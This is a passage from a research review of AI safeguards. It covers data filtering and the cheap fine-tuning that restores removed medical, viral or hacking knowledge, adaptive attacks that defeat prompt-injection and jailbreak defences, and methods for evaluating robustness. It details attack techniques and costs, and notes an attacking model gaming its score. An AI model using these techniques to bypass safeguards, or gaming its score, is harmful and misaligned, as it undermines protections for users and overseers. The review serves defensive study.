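Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, put the removed documents to use. Their method also filters out medical documents, up to 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting the most medical of them. In simplified form,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; D_F),$$

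where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $D_F$ is the set of medical documents, $\ell$ is the prediction error, $\eta$ is the current learning rate and $c$ sets the strength. Ordinary training moves in the opposite direction, to reduce the error.

The table shows how many thousand tokens of medical articles an attacker needed to lower each model's error on such articles to that of an unfiltered model of the same size.

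| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130 | 160 | 170 | 390 |
| 224 million | 120 | 180 | 170 | 470 |
| 521 million | 120 | 180 | 160 | 1,580 |
| 1,030 million | 100 | 230 | 150 | 2,090 |

At the largest model size, relearning took more than 20 times as many tokens with DETER as with document filtering alone, and DETER did little harm to performance on general text. But relearning still took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the number used in pretraining, and the attacked model matched the unfiltered model in every case.

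Measuring recovery by prediction error may make it look easier than it is, since a model could pick up the style and vocabulary of medical articles before it learns much medicine. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their largest model to about 16 million tokens, after which the DETER version was still worse at medical questions than the version with document filtering alone.

### Protein models

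*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use them, for example, to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. These models are often small and open, and some could help a person design a dangerous virus. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data.

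Filtering weakened the models' performance on viral proteins but barely affected it on other proteins. When all viral proteins were removed from the training data, scaling from the smallest to the largest model improved predictions of the effects of viral mutations only 36% as much as it did without filtering. For non-viral proteins, the improvement was 99% as large. The 36% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 13% to 60%, and Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once.

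They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had removed. Every model caught up with its unfiltered counterpart in predicting viral sequences. The largest took 12 to 20 hours on an H100, a standard AI chip. Renting one for that long would cost $47 to $79. The models became slightly worse at other proteins, but the loss was small compared with the gain.

### The price of undoing a filter

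These studies measure tamper resistance by how much fine-tuning it takes to bring a filtered model up to the level of an unfiltered model of the same size. Like robust accuracy, the measured amount is an upper bound on the safeguard's real strength, because a better attack may need less fine-tuning. The measurement also requires a matching unfiltered model, which outside testers of a commercial model rarely have.

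A common rule of thumb puts the computation needed for training at

$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations for a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens. Under Maiwald and colleagues' assumptions about chip prices and efficiency, $10^{18}$ operations cost about $3.30. The table applies this price to the attacks. Its first row is an illustration, assuming that a post-training safeguard fails after 300 steps of the kind O'Brien and colleagues used.

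| Safeguard | Parameters | Fine-tuning tokens | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training safeguard | 6.9 billion | 9 million | $1.25 |
| Filtering by O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 305 million | $42 |
| Filtering by Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | up to 1.4 billion | $47–79 |
| Document filtering by Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | 0.10 million | $0.002 |
| DETER | 1 billion | 2.09 million | $0.04 |

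O'Brien and colleagues claim that their filter outperforms post-training safeguards by more than an order of magnitude, while Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the same filter would cost less than $100. Both can be true, because a large relative improvement can still leave the absolute cost low. A safeguard that costs 33 times as much to remove as one that costs $1.25 to remove still costs only about $41. DETER's twentyfold improvement likewise raises the cost of removal from a fraction of a cent to four cents, though on a much smaller model.

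The $42 is the price of the longest attack O'Brien and colleagues ran. Maiwald and colleagues treat that attack as enough to restore the lost knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant to it, so full recovery may cost more. Even five times as much training would cost only about $210, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. By the same calculation, training the model from scratch would cost about $75,000, so anyone who has the removed documents saves a great deal by starting from the published weights.

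### The price of the data

The attackers in these studies got their data free, because the researchers had already collected and sorted the removed material and used it, or something very like it, for the attack. O'Brien and colleagues think that data may be the main obstacle. They cite a cost of more than $200,000 for the WMDP datasets and tests, which cover a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They suggest that a good set of attack documents might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help, which would make the data hundreds of times as expensive as the computation. Truly dangerous material could be even harder to assemble, although nobody has measured how good the data has to be for an attack to work.

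How well data filtering protects depends heavily on the subject. Maiwald and colleagues note that most of the relevant protein data is public, so their estimate of about $80 may be close to the full cost for someone with the skill to do the training. In medicine, an attacker can download millions of articles. Filtering protects most where useful knowledge is scattered, secret or hard for a non-expert to recognise.

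A developer can also avoid helping an attacker collect the removed data. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the removed documents. Maiwald and colleagues withheld both their models and the removed data. They found that the models did well on a particular family of viruses only if they had seen proteins from that family, and did not readily generalise from other families. They take this as encouragement for controlling access to the most dangerous biological data, since a model could not easily work out what was missing.

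### Recovery cost and model size

Rathi and Radford agree with Maiwald and colleagues that filtering lowers performance on the filtered subject more in larger models. The reason seems to be that unfiltered models improve faster with size on that subject than filtered models do.

The two studies disagree about recovery. Rathi and Radford found that larger models caught up after fine-tuning equal to a smaller share of their pretraining, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that the share grew with model size. Part of the disagreement arises because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, which makes an attack of constant length a smaller share, while Maiwald and colleagues used about 315 billion tokens at every size.

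In Glarou and Jaggi's tests of document filtering, the number of attack tokens fell slightly as the models grew. But for the protein models, the published computation figures imply a rise from 0.3–0.5 billion tokens at 150 million parameters to about 1.1 billion at 650 million. The largest model needed between 0.9 and 1.4 billion, so the rise may have stopped there. Language models might relearn medicine quickly because they already know related subjects such as biology, while knowledge of one family of viral proteins helps little with another. None of these studies tests that explanation.

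In both cases, recovering the knowledge costs more money in a larger model, because each token takes more computation. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues' models. At the same price per operation, training it on 305 million tokens would cost about $17,000 if it used all its parameters for each token. It uses only some of them, so the actual cost would be lower. This estimate assumes that a larger model needs the same number of tokens. The attacker would also need enough chips to hold the model, which would deter many individuals but not a well-funded group.

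Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit of filtering could eventually reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from a few examples in a prompt. These controlled comparisons include no model larger than 6.9 billion parameters, so they cannot show at what size that might happen.

### Filtering in released models

Developers have removed dangerous material from the training data of several released models. Maiwald and colleagues' examples include the language models Llama 3 and Gemma 3, and two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, whose designers left out large sets of viral data. Other researchers improved some of Evo 2's abilities by training it on excluded genomes, but without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, they could not tell how much of the lost ability had returned. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that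 developers of leading language models mentioned filtering but did not say precisely what they had removed or how well the filtering had worked.

Moonshot gave more detail when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company noticed that the model's hacking ability rose as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot removed security-related material from two later stages of training and kept general programming tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

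| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81 |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3 |

The cuts had a small effect. All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 18, 17 and 7), which suggests that the test has 21 tasks or a multiple of that. If it has 21, the cuts lowered the model's score by two tasks, which could easily be chance. Either way, the model kept most of its improvement over Kimi K3.

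This was also a much weaker intervention than the one O'Brien and colleagues tested. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the cuts could not remove what K3 had already learned in pretraining. Hacking ability may also be harder to filter out, because much of it is ordinary skill at reading and writing code. Removing everything that contributes to that skill would make the model a poor programming assistant.

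An outside test supports the view that the released model is still good at hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute compared it with Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June, on simulated networks built for testing attacks. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports similar performance on three new networks, a first for an open model, although neither model completed the hardest one. The institute had no unfiltered version to compare, so its test can't measure how much the filtering achieved. It does show how much ability remained in weights that anyone can download, before any attacker tried to restore what the filtering had removed.

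## Tests of many language-model defences by people, optimizers and AI agents

Besides using perplexity filters, randomized prompts and filtered training data, developers add protective instructions to a language model's prompt, train the model to resist attacks, screen its input with a separate detector, or limit the actions it can take. Designers had mostly tested such defences with static attacks or weak general-purpose searches. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve such defences adaptively and got past all of them, most more than 90% of the time.

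### The four attack methods

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could fail at all, so they did not limit the attacker to a small computing budget. They used four methods:

- GCG, the gradient search for jailbreak strings, which they ran against only one defence because gradient methods are still unreliable for text
- reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model proposed a text, saw the response and a score, tried again for five rounds, and then received further training that favoured its best attempts
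- an evolutionary search, in which one language model rewrote promising earlier attempts and another scored the results, for up to 800 queries
- a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes

Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent uses tools to handle messages, files and travel bookings. The jailbreak tests used HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Nasr and colleagues checked every attack by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to raise its score without achieving its goal. One attacking model did so by repeating the target phrase many times.

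The table gives attack success rates for one defence of each type.

| Defence | How it works | Static attack (%) | Adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which parts of the prompt to trust | as low as 1 | over 95 |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 2 | 96 |
| PIGuard | Looks for injected instructions with a small classifier | 0 | 71 |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 23 | 95 |

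MELON's second run replaces the user's request with a neutral one. If the agent takes the same action again, MELON attributes the action to an instruction in the data. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without using any information about MELON, because some injections happened to work only in the first run. An attacker with full knowledge of the defence soon wrote injections designed to work only in the first run, which raised the success rate to 95%.

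Spotlighting's 1% attack success rate is mostly due to the model it was protecting, MetaSecAlign, on which the static attack succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it. GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack with no added defence, yet the search succeeded on 75% of its tasks.

With Spotlighting, the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini fell to 47%. With about 80 cases per test, that drop is too large to be explained by the choice of tasks. Nasr and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that prompt-based defences add no robustness. They expect a larger search to succeed against GPT-5 Mini too.

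### Which of the twelve were attack-agnostic

Seven of the twelve are not attack-agnostic, because their designers used attacks to train or tune them. RPO tunes a protective prompt against earlier jailbreaks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on injected instructions, and three detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard) learn from collections of known attacks. Data Sentinel trains its detector against a simulated attacker that adapts during training. Google's Model Armor is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily classify it.

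Three of the other defences are attack-agnostic because they use no attack examples. They are Spotlighting, MELON and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The adaptive search succeeded about 95% of the time or more against each of them on at least one model. Leaving attack examples out of the design is therefore not enough to make a defence robust.

Circuit breaking is a borderline case of an attack-agnostic defence. Nasr and colleagues group it with the defences trained on known attacks, but it acts on how the model processes harmful text, so in principle it should also work against unfamiliar jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning nevertheless found a successful attack for every HarmBench request tested.

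The trained detectors did little better. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search succeeded at least 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor. The search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a real attacker might not, but people in the competition also got past the detectors without it. PIGuard was the most resistant, with the search succeeding 71% of the time. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%, so it may have stopped some attacks simply by blocking a lot of text.

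The twelve defences include no perplexity filter, smoothing method or certified model, so the study does not test those defences directly and cannot contradict a certificate. However, many of the successful injections read like ordinary office notes, which a perplexity filter would probably pass. Nasr and colleagues chose the twelve to cover a range of techniques, so their results do not estimate how often defences fail in general. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study that bypassed all eight prompt-injection defences it examined.

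### People against an automated search

The competition and the search overlapped on 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and a defence. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favours people. A scenario counts as broken if any participant broke it, and up to several hundred people may have tried. The search ran only once per scenario, although its results vary a lot between runs. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. One run of the search was thus roughly as good as one committed participant, and the crowd's advantage came from many people trying different ideas.

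The competition also shows why a low success rate per attempt can mislead. On most models, only a few percent of submissions succeeded, but the total included entries from beginners and repeats of the same text. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, submissions succeeded more often with Spotlighting (44%) than without it (29%). Spotlighting is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The difference may instead reflect who attempted each version and how much effort they put in.

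Once someone finds an attack, others can reuse it, so a defender has to withstand the best attack that anyone has shared. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes another large public competition, in which attacks that worked on one model usually worked on others. One prompt succeeded 58% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 45% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

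Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in programming tasks. An automated adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The lower observed figure suggests that some targets are much harder than others, but a single-attempt rate still greatly understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

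### AI agents that write the attacks

A shortage of experts has limited adaptive attacks, because an expert has had to study each defence and write code to beat it. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could fully automate this work for image defences. AI agents can now do part of it.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents can break image defences without human help. The agent receives a defence's paper and code and must produce altered images that defeat it. To build the test, the researchers searched 612,495 papers and selected 211 that described sufficiently different defences and had public code. They could get the code to work for only 46 of these papers, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, co-written by Carlini, that presents published defences as exercises in simple code.

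The latest published scores, from July 2025, are in a revised version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues:

| Attacker | Research code broken (%) | Student exercises broken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30 | 79 |
| Best combination of agents | 37 | 87 |

By March 2025, the best agent had broken 21% of the defences in research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was nearly as good as Opus 4 on the exercises but much worse on research code. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from working with messy, poorly documented programs. Models have become far better at programming since July 2025, so a current agent would probably break more.

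The other 63% of the defences are not necessarily robust, because an agent may fail to attack a weak defence whose code it cannot handle. Some successes may not be definitive breaks of the original defence, because the researchers may have tested a simplified version or chosen poor settings. Some of the defences already had published attacks that a model could have seen in training, but giving an agent the attack paper did not noticeably improve its results in the first version of the study.

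*Claudini* (2026) had agents invent attack algorithms for language models. Each agent could read more than 30 published methods and their results, write a new one, test it within a fixed computing budget and try again. The best new algorithms clearly outperformed all the published ones. Some also worked on a model trained to resist prompt injection, although the agents had developed them on other models and for a different task.

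Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning known methods, and new ideas were rare. The agents did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. Even so, designers can no longer rely on a shortage of experts to protect a defence from serious attack. *Claudini* proposes automated attacks of this kind as a minimum test for new defences.

### A cheap automated attack on ten defences

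Nasr and colleagues' attacks took a lot of computation. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten prompt-injection defences against a much weaker attacker, which does not know which defence is in place or what the user will ask. In each of only six rounds, the attacker plants a text, counts how many user requests the text diverts, and has a language model work out why earlier texts failed and write a better one.

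The table gives attack success rates with GPT-4o mini as the agent. AutoDojo succeeded 52.4% of the time on this agent without a defence.

| Defence | Static attack (%) | AutoDojo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DataFilter, which removes suspected injections | 12.6 | 33.4 |
| PIGuard | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| Protect AI | 7.2 | 15.4 |
| DRIFT, which restricts the agent's actions | 2.6 | 6.4 |

Progent, another defence that restricts actions, held AutoDojo to 7.7%, with no clear rise over the static attack. CaMeL, a third such defence, was the most effective overall. DRIFT was weaker than might be expected from its design because it also uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, and an attacker can try to mislead that model.

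The filters failed most often when the user left the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. AutoDojo succeeded against PIGuard on 54% of these tasks, compared with 17% of tasks the user had fully specified. An injection in a to-do list can look like any other item, so a filter that searches for suspicious commands has little to detect. AutoDojo succeeded on at most 11% of tasks of any kind against Progent, DRIFT and the newer ROPE, which checks where sensitive values came from.

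These low rates probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve. AutoDojo reached 28% against PIGuard, while Nasr and colleagues reached 71% with up to 800 queries, although the teams used different agents. Some *AutoDojo* researchers also helped design ROPE and DRIFT, so the results for those defences are not independent. They also helped design PIGuard, but their attack still exposed its weakness.

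### Why restricting actions is a stronger kind of protection

Progent gives the agent a list of permitted actions, including which tools it may use and with what inputs. A language model writes the list from the user's request, and an ordinary program then checks every action against it. CaMeL turns the user's request into a short program before the agent reads any untrusted text. It also labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it, and checks these labels before any tool runs.

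For example, a user might ask an assistant to send a colleague meeting notes in which someone has hidden an instruction to forward the user's passwords too. CaMeL has already fixed the steps as opening the notes and sending them to the colleague, so the hidden instruction cannot add a third step, however persuasive it is. If the notes instead supplied a false address for the colleague, the label would show that the address came from an untrusted document, and a suitable rule would block the message.

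Unlike a filter, the action check does not depend on assumptions about the attack text. If the rules forbid an action, the program blocks it whatever the attacker writes, much as a certificate covers every change inside a norm ball. This makes such designs attack-agnostic in a stronger sense than Spotlighting or MELON, whose designers left out attack examples but still relied on how a model would react to the text. Nasr and colleagues therefore left CaMeL and other designs that plan before reading untrusted data out of the twelve defences, because the researchers' attack could not have succeeded against such designs in most of the chosen tasks.

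Like a certificate, the guarantee holds only if certain conditions are met. Every action must pass through the check, the code must be correct, and the rules must permit only what the user wants. If the user pastes in an attacker's text, the system treats it as trusted. An attacker can also stay within the rules by misusing permitted actions or planting a false statement that the agent repeats in a summary. The CaMeL paper itself demonstrates two indirect ways private information could leak, one of which uses errors that the attacker deliberately triggers.

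### Adaptive attacks on agents with restricted actions

Attackers have tested these designs much less than filters. Narisetty and colleagues attacked Progent with injections that presented the harmful action as a necessary, approved step, to try to get the language model writing Progent's rules to permit it. The agent and the rule-writer were both Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time against Progent.

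As with ME-Net, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, so it was probably weak. Narisetty and colleagues wrote a single template by hand and did not optimize it. They acknowledge that its gentler wording may have made the agent itself less likely to obey. Their employer, LaunchSafe, also builds security tools on the same principle. The result is encouraging for Progent, but the test was much less demanding than those Nasr and colleagues ran.

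*APEX* (2026) reports a less favourable result for CaMeL. On part of the ASB benchmark, which gives the agent extra tools made for the attack, an adaptive search raised the success rate against CaMeL from 10.75% to 26.25%. The same search reached 29.5% against MELON, so CaMeL's advantage was small. CaMeL's guarantee depends on having suitable rules for every tool, and the extra tools may have lacked them. The paper's own defence, also called APEX, allowed no successful attacks in this test, but only its designers have tested it. *RATION* (2026) describes another system that controls an agent's access to tools. Its designers gave adaptive attackers up to 200 runs per task, and some attacks succeeded.

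### The cost in usefulness

CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as much text. The tests in *APEX* used one model throughout, and show how much a defence's effect on task completion depends on the tasks. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

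| Defence | AgentDojo | ASB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 88.2 |
| Progent | 87.6 | 52.9 |
| CaMeL | 76.3 | 88.2 |
| DRIFT | 76.3 | 47.1 |
| APEX | 86.6 | 90.2 |

The ASB percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 51, so APEX's lead over the undefended agent is one task. Progent's loss of 18 tasks on ASB is too large to be chance. But in *AutoDojo*, Progent lost at most seven percentage points, and CaMeL lost the most on four of the five models.

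The quality of the rules probably explains some of this variation. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, where a small model wrote Progent's rules, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many calls to the language model.

Better rules cannot fully remove the trade-off between security and usefulness, because some useful tasks require the agent to follow instructions in untrusted text. If a user asks an assistant to carry out the requests in an e-mail, nobody can list the permitted actions before reading it. Progent and DRIFT often allow only reading in such cases, which stops the attack but leaves the task undone. A system can instead ask the user to approve each action, but people who get many such questions tend to stop reading them, and an attacker can word a request to look routine.

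## Which evaluation standard should apply

Most defences that outsiders broke had passed their designers' own tests, so readers of a new defence paper have to judge the test as well as the defence. Since 2019, researchers have proposed checklists, standard attacks and ways to test the attacks themselves.

### The 2019 checklist and its warning signs

Carlini and colleagues sorted common evaluation mistakes by severity, the worst of which can invalidate a whole evaluation. To avoid those, designers should state a precise threat model, run adaptive attacks on the complete defence, report accuracy on clean inputs, describe every attack with its settings, and release the code and the trained model. Released code saves outsiders a lot of work. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them.

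Other items apply to particular kinds of defence. Testers of a randomized defence should also attack it with the randomness fixed, because an attack that fails even then is probably faulty. When designers claim general robustness, as many do for attack-agnostic defences, Carlini and colleagues suggest testing the defence on rotated and shifted images, random noise, and the kinds of corruption that occur in practice. The designers must not train on these changes, or the test will no longer measure generality.

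Some results are a sign that an attack is not working properly:

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the defence is probably masking gradients |
| An attack with no limit on distortion succeeds less than 100% of the time | The attacker could simply submit an image from another class |
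| Success falls when the attacker may make larger changes | All the smaller changes are still allowed |
| Success rises when the number of steps doubles | The search had not finished |
| Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the attack missed | The search is overlooking easy targets |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an $L_\infty$ change of 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, so no classifier can do better on CIFAR-10 than the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. If a paper reports 30% accuracy against changes of that size, its attack must be faulty.

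A reader can check for these signs using only the published results. But Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could satisfy the whole checklist, and that some of the strongest defences do not. Later evaluations support the warning. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues weakened or broke came out after the checklist, and their designers had attempted adaptive attacks.

### Scoring each input by its worst attack

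An attacker can choose a different method for each input, so testers should do the same. If $A$ is the set of attacks tried on $n$ inputs, robust accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{a \in A}\; \text{correct}(a(x_i)),$$

where "correct" is 1 if the defence gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on images 1 to 50 of a set of 100, and another on images 41 to 90. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but the classifier withstands both on only ten images, so its robust accuracy is 10%.

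DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, averaged results over attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) lists this among the platform's shortcomings. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, also objected that it tested every defence with attacks made for undefended models.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

PGD often fails because the tester chose a bad step size or an unsuitable objective. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which makes these choices automatically. Its version of PGD starts with a step size twice the maximum allowed change. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps helped or if the search has stalled, and continues from the best point so far.

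The objective matters because a network can hide its gradients just by producing large scores. Suppose the scores for three classes are 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct. Multiplying all three by 1,000 leaves the answer unchanged, but the network becomes so confident that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero. Croce and Hein therefore added an objective that does not depend on scale:

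$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the correct class's score, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it equals $-(10-6)/(10-2) = -0.5$, with or without the factor of 1,000.

AutoAttack runs this search with both objectives. It adds FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and Square Attack, which needs only the network's scores. Each attack runs only on images that the previous ones failed to fool, so an image counts as correctly classified only if every attack fails on it. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For all but two classifiers, accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 it was more than ten percentage points lower.

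For each model, the RobustBench leaderboard lists AutoAttack's result and that of the strongest known attack, and it flags models on which AutoAttack may be unreliable. Croce and colleagues exclude networks that have mostly zero gradients, use randomness, or solve an optimization problem for each input, because no standard attack works reliably on them. These rules exclude JPEG compression, ME-Net, diffusion purification and randomized smoothing. The leaderboard is therefore a good guide to adversarially trained networks but of little use for judging most attack-agnostic defences.

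*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that AutoAttack is unrealistically strong at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, because simple detectors can spot nearly all of its images. But AutoAttack doesn't try to avoid detection, so these detection rates were measured against a static attack. An attacker facing a detector would search for images that also evade it, as Tramèr and colleagues did against *The Odds are Odd*.

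### Finding out why an attack failed

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, developed six automatic checks for attacks that follow gradients, each with a suggested repair:

| What the check detects | Repair |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the software cannot compute it | Approximate the step that causes the problem, as BPDA does |
| The loss varies by 10% or more between almost identical inputs | Average over many random changes |
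| The search found an adversarial example but returned a later failure | Return the best point found |
| The loss was still falling noticeably in the last ten steps | Use more or larger steps |
| The attack fools a substitute model but not the real defence | Attack the whole defence |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Choose another objective |

The third problem is a programming mistake that can make an attack discard an adversarial example it has already found. Pintor and colleagues found this mistake in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. In one test of a defence that transforms its input, it affected 33% of the images.

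They applied the checks to seven defences whose original evaluations were flawed or weak, using 100 images for each. At least one check detected a problem in each of these evaluations, and none did in two sound evaluations. Repairing the attacks reduced the defences' accuracy from 32–95% to 0–9%. The 9% was for k-Winners-Take-All, where two checks still detected problems with the repaired attack, correctly, since Tramèr and colleagues had reduced that defence's accuracy almost to zero.

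An alarm does not always mean that the accuracy figure is badly wrong. Pintor and colleagues also tested six newer robust models, and on each of them the attack sometimes failed even with unlimited changes. One of the models came from Rebuffi and colleagues, and the strongest known attack had lowered the accuracy of that team's top RobustBench entry only from 66.58% to 66.56%. Pintor and colleagues caution that an evaluation with no alarms may still have missed a stronger attack.

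### Planting a weakness for the attack to find

A more direct way to test an attack is to give it something to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this in four steps:

1. Take an image and make random altered copies of it, some well inside the norm ball and some on its edge.
2. Keep the defended network but replace its last layer with one trained to tell the inner copies from the edge copies.
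3. Check that the new classifier separates them perfectly. Every edge copy is then an adversarial example, because it is within the allowed distance and gets a different answer from the original image.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier.

Zimmermann and colleagues test an attack on a modified version of the defence that is known to have adversarial examples. The attack fails the test if it finds one less than 95% of the time. If an attack misses a weakness known to exist, its failure to break the original defence is poor evidence that the defence has no weaknesses.

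The test can be too easy, so they also measure how often random search succeeds with about as many tries as the attack. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds. If random search then succeeds almost as often, the attack is probably weak.

The test has two versions for defences with a detector. In one, the attack must find a planted example that the detector accepts, and in the other, one that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

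They tried the test on the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven failed. Nobody had yet broken two of those eleven defences:

- The attack on a defence by Sarkar and colleagues found the planted weakness 4% of the time. The code had let part of the network keep adjusting itself during the attack. With that fixed and more steps, accuracy fell from 60% to at most 1%.
- The attack on a detector by Yang and colleagues ignored the detector and scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. An attack that included the detector scored 99% and cut accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

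Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack moved images away from the label the network had predicted, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test could not reveal this flaw because the modified classifier makes no mistakes on the original images. In the other, the planted weakness was so easy to find that random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

The test rejected eleven of the thirteen flawed evaluations, a much better record than the checklist's. Because the sample included no sound evaluations, the result does not show how often the test would reject one. Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, even though they had broken the defences they targeted. A failed test is therefore a reason to distrust the evaluation, but it does not show that the defence is weak or even that the attack is useless.

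This test replaces the last layer of a classifier, so designers of other defences would need their own version. For a prompt filter, they could secretly exempt messages on one ordinary subject and check whether the attacker's search finds the exemption.

### Why language models are harder to test

An image classifier is either right or wrong, but a harmful answer has no formal definition. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes research on language-model defences hard to assess. Testers usually ask another language model to judge the answers. Some judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. An attack that fools the chatbot may also fool the judge.

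When few answers are harmful, a judge with small error rates can still flag more harmless answers than harmful ones. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, and the judge misses 20% of those and flags 5% of the harmless ones. The measured success rate would be 6.5%, and three-quarters of the flagged answers would be harmless.

The judge can also bias the results towards a defence that uses the same judge to block answers, because it has already rated every answer that gets through as harmless. Testers should use a different judge from the defence's own and have people check a sample. Prompt injection is easier to measure, because a simulated workplace such as AgentDojo can record whether the agent sent a forbidden e-mail.

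Chatbot users can write anything, without a norm ball to limit their inputs, and gradients are of little help in searching over text. Rando and colleagues noted that people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs, though Nasr and colleagues later narrowed that gap with their search method.

Researchers studying poisoning also need a clean model for comparison, which can cost millions of dollars to train at the largest sizes. An attacker who fine-tunes a model can change all its weights, and there are often 1,000 times as many weights as numbers in an input, so testers have many more settings to get wrong. Commercial systems change without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

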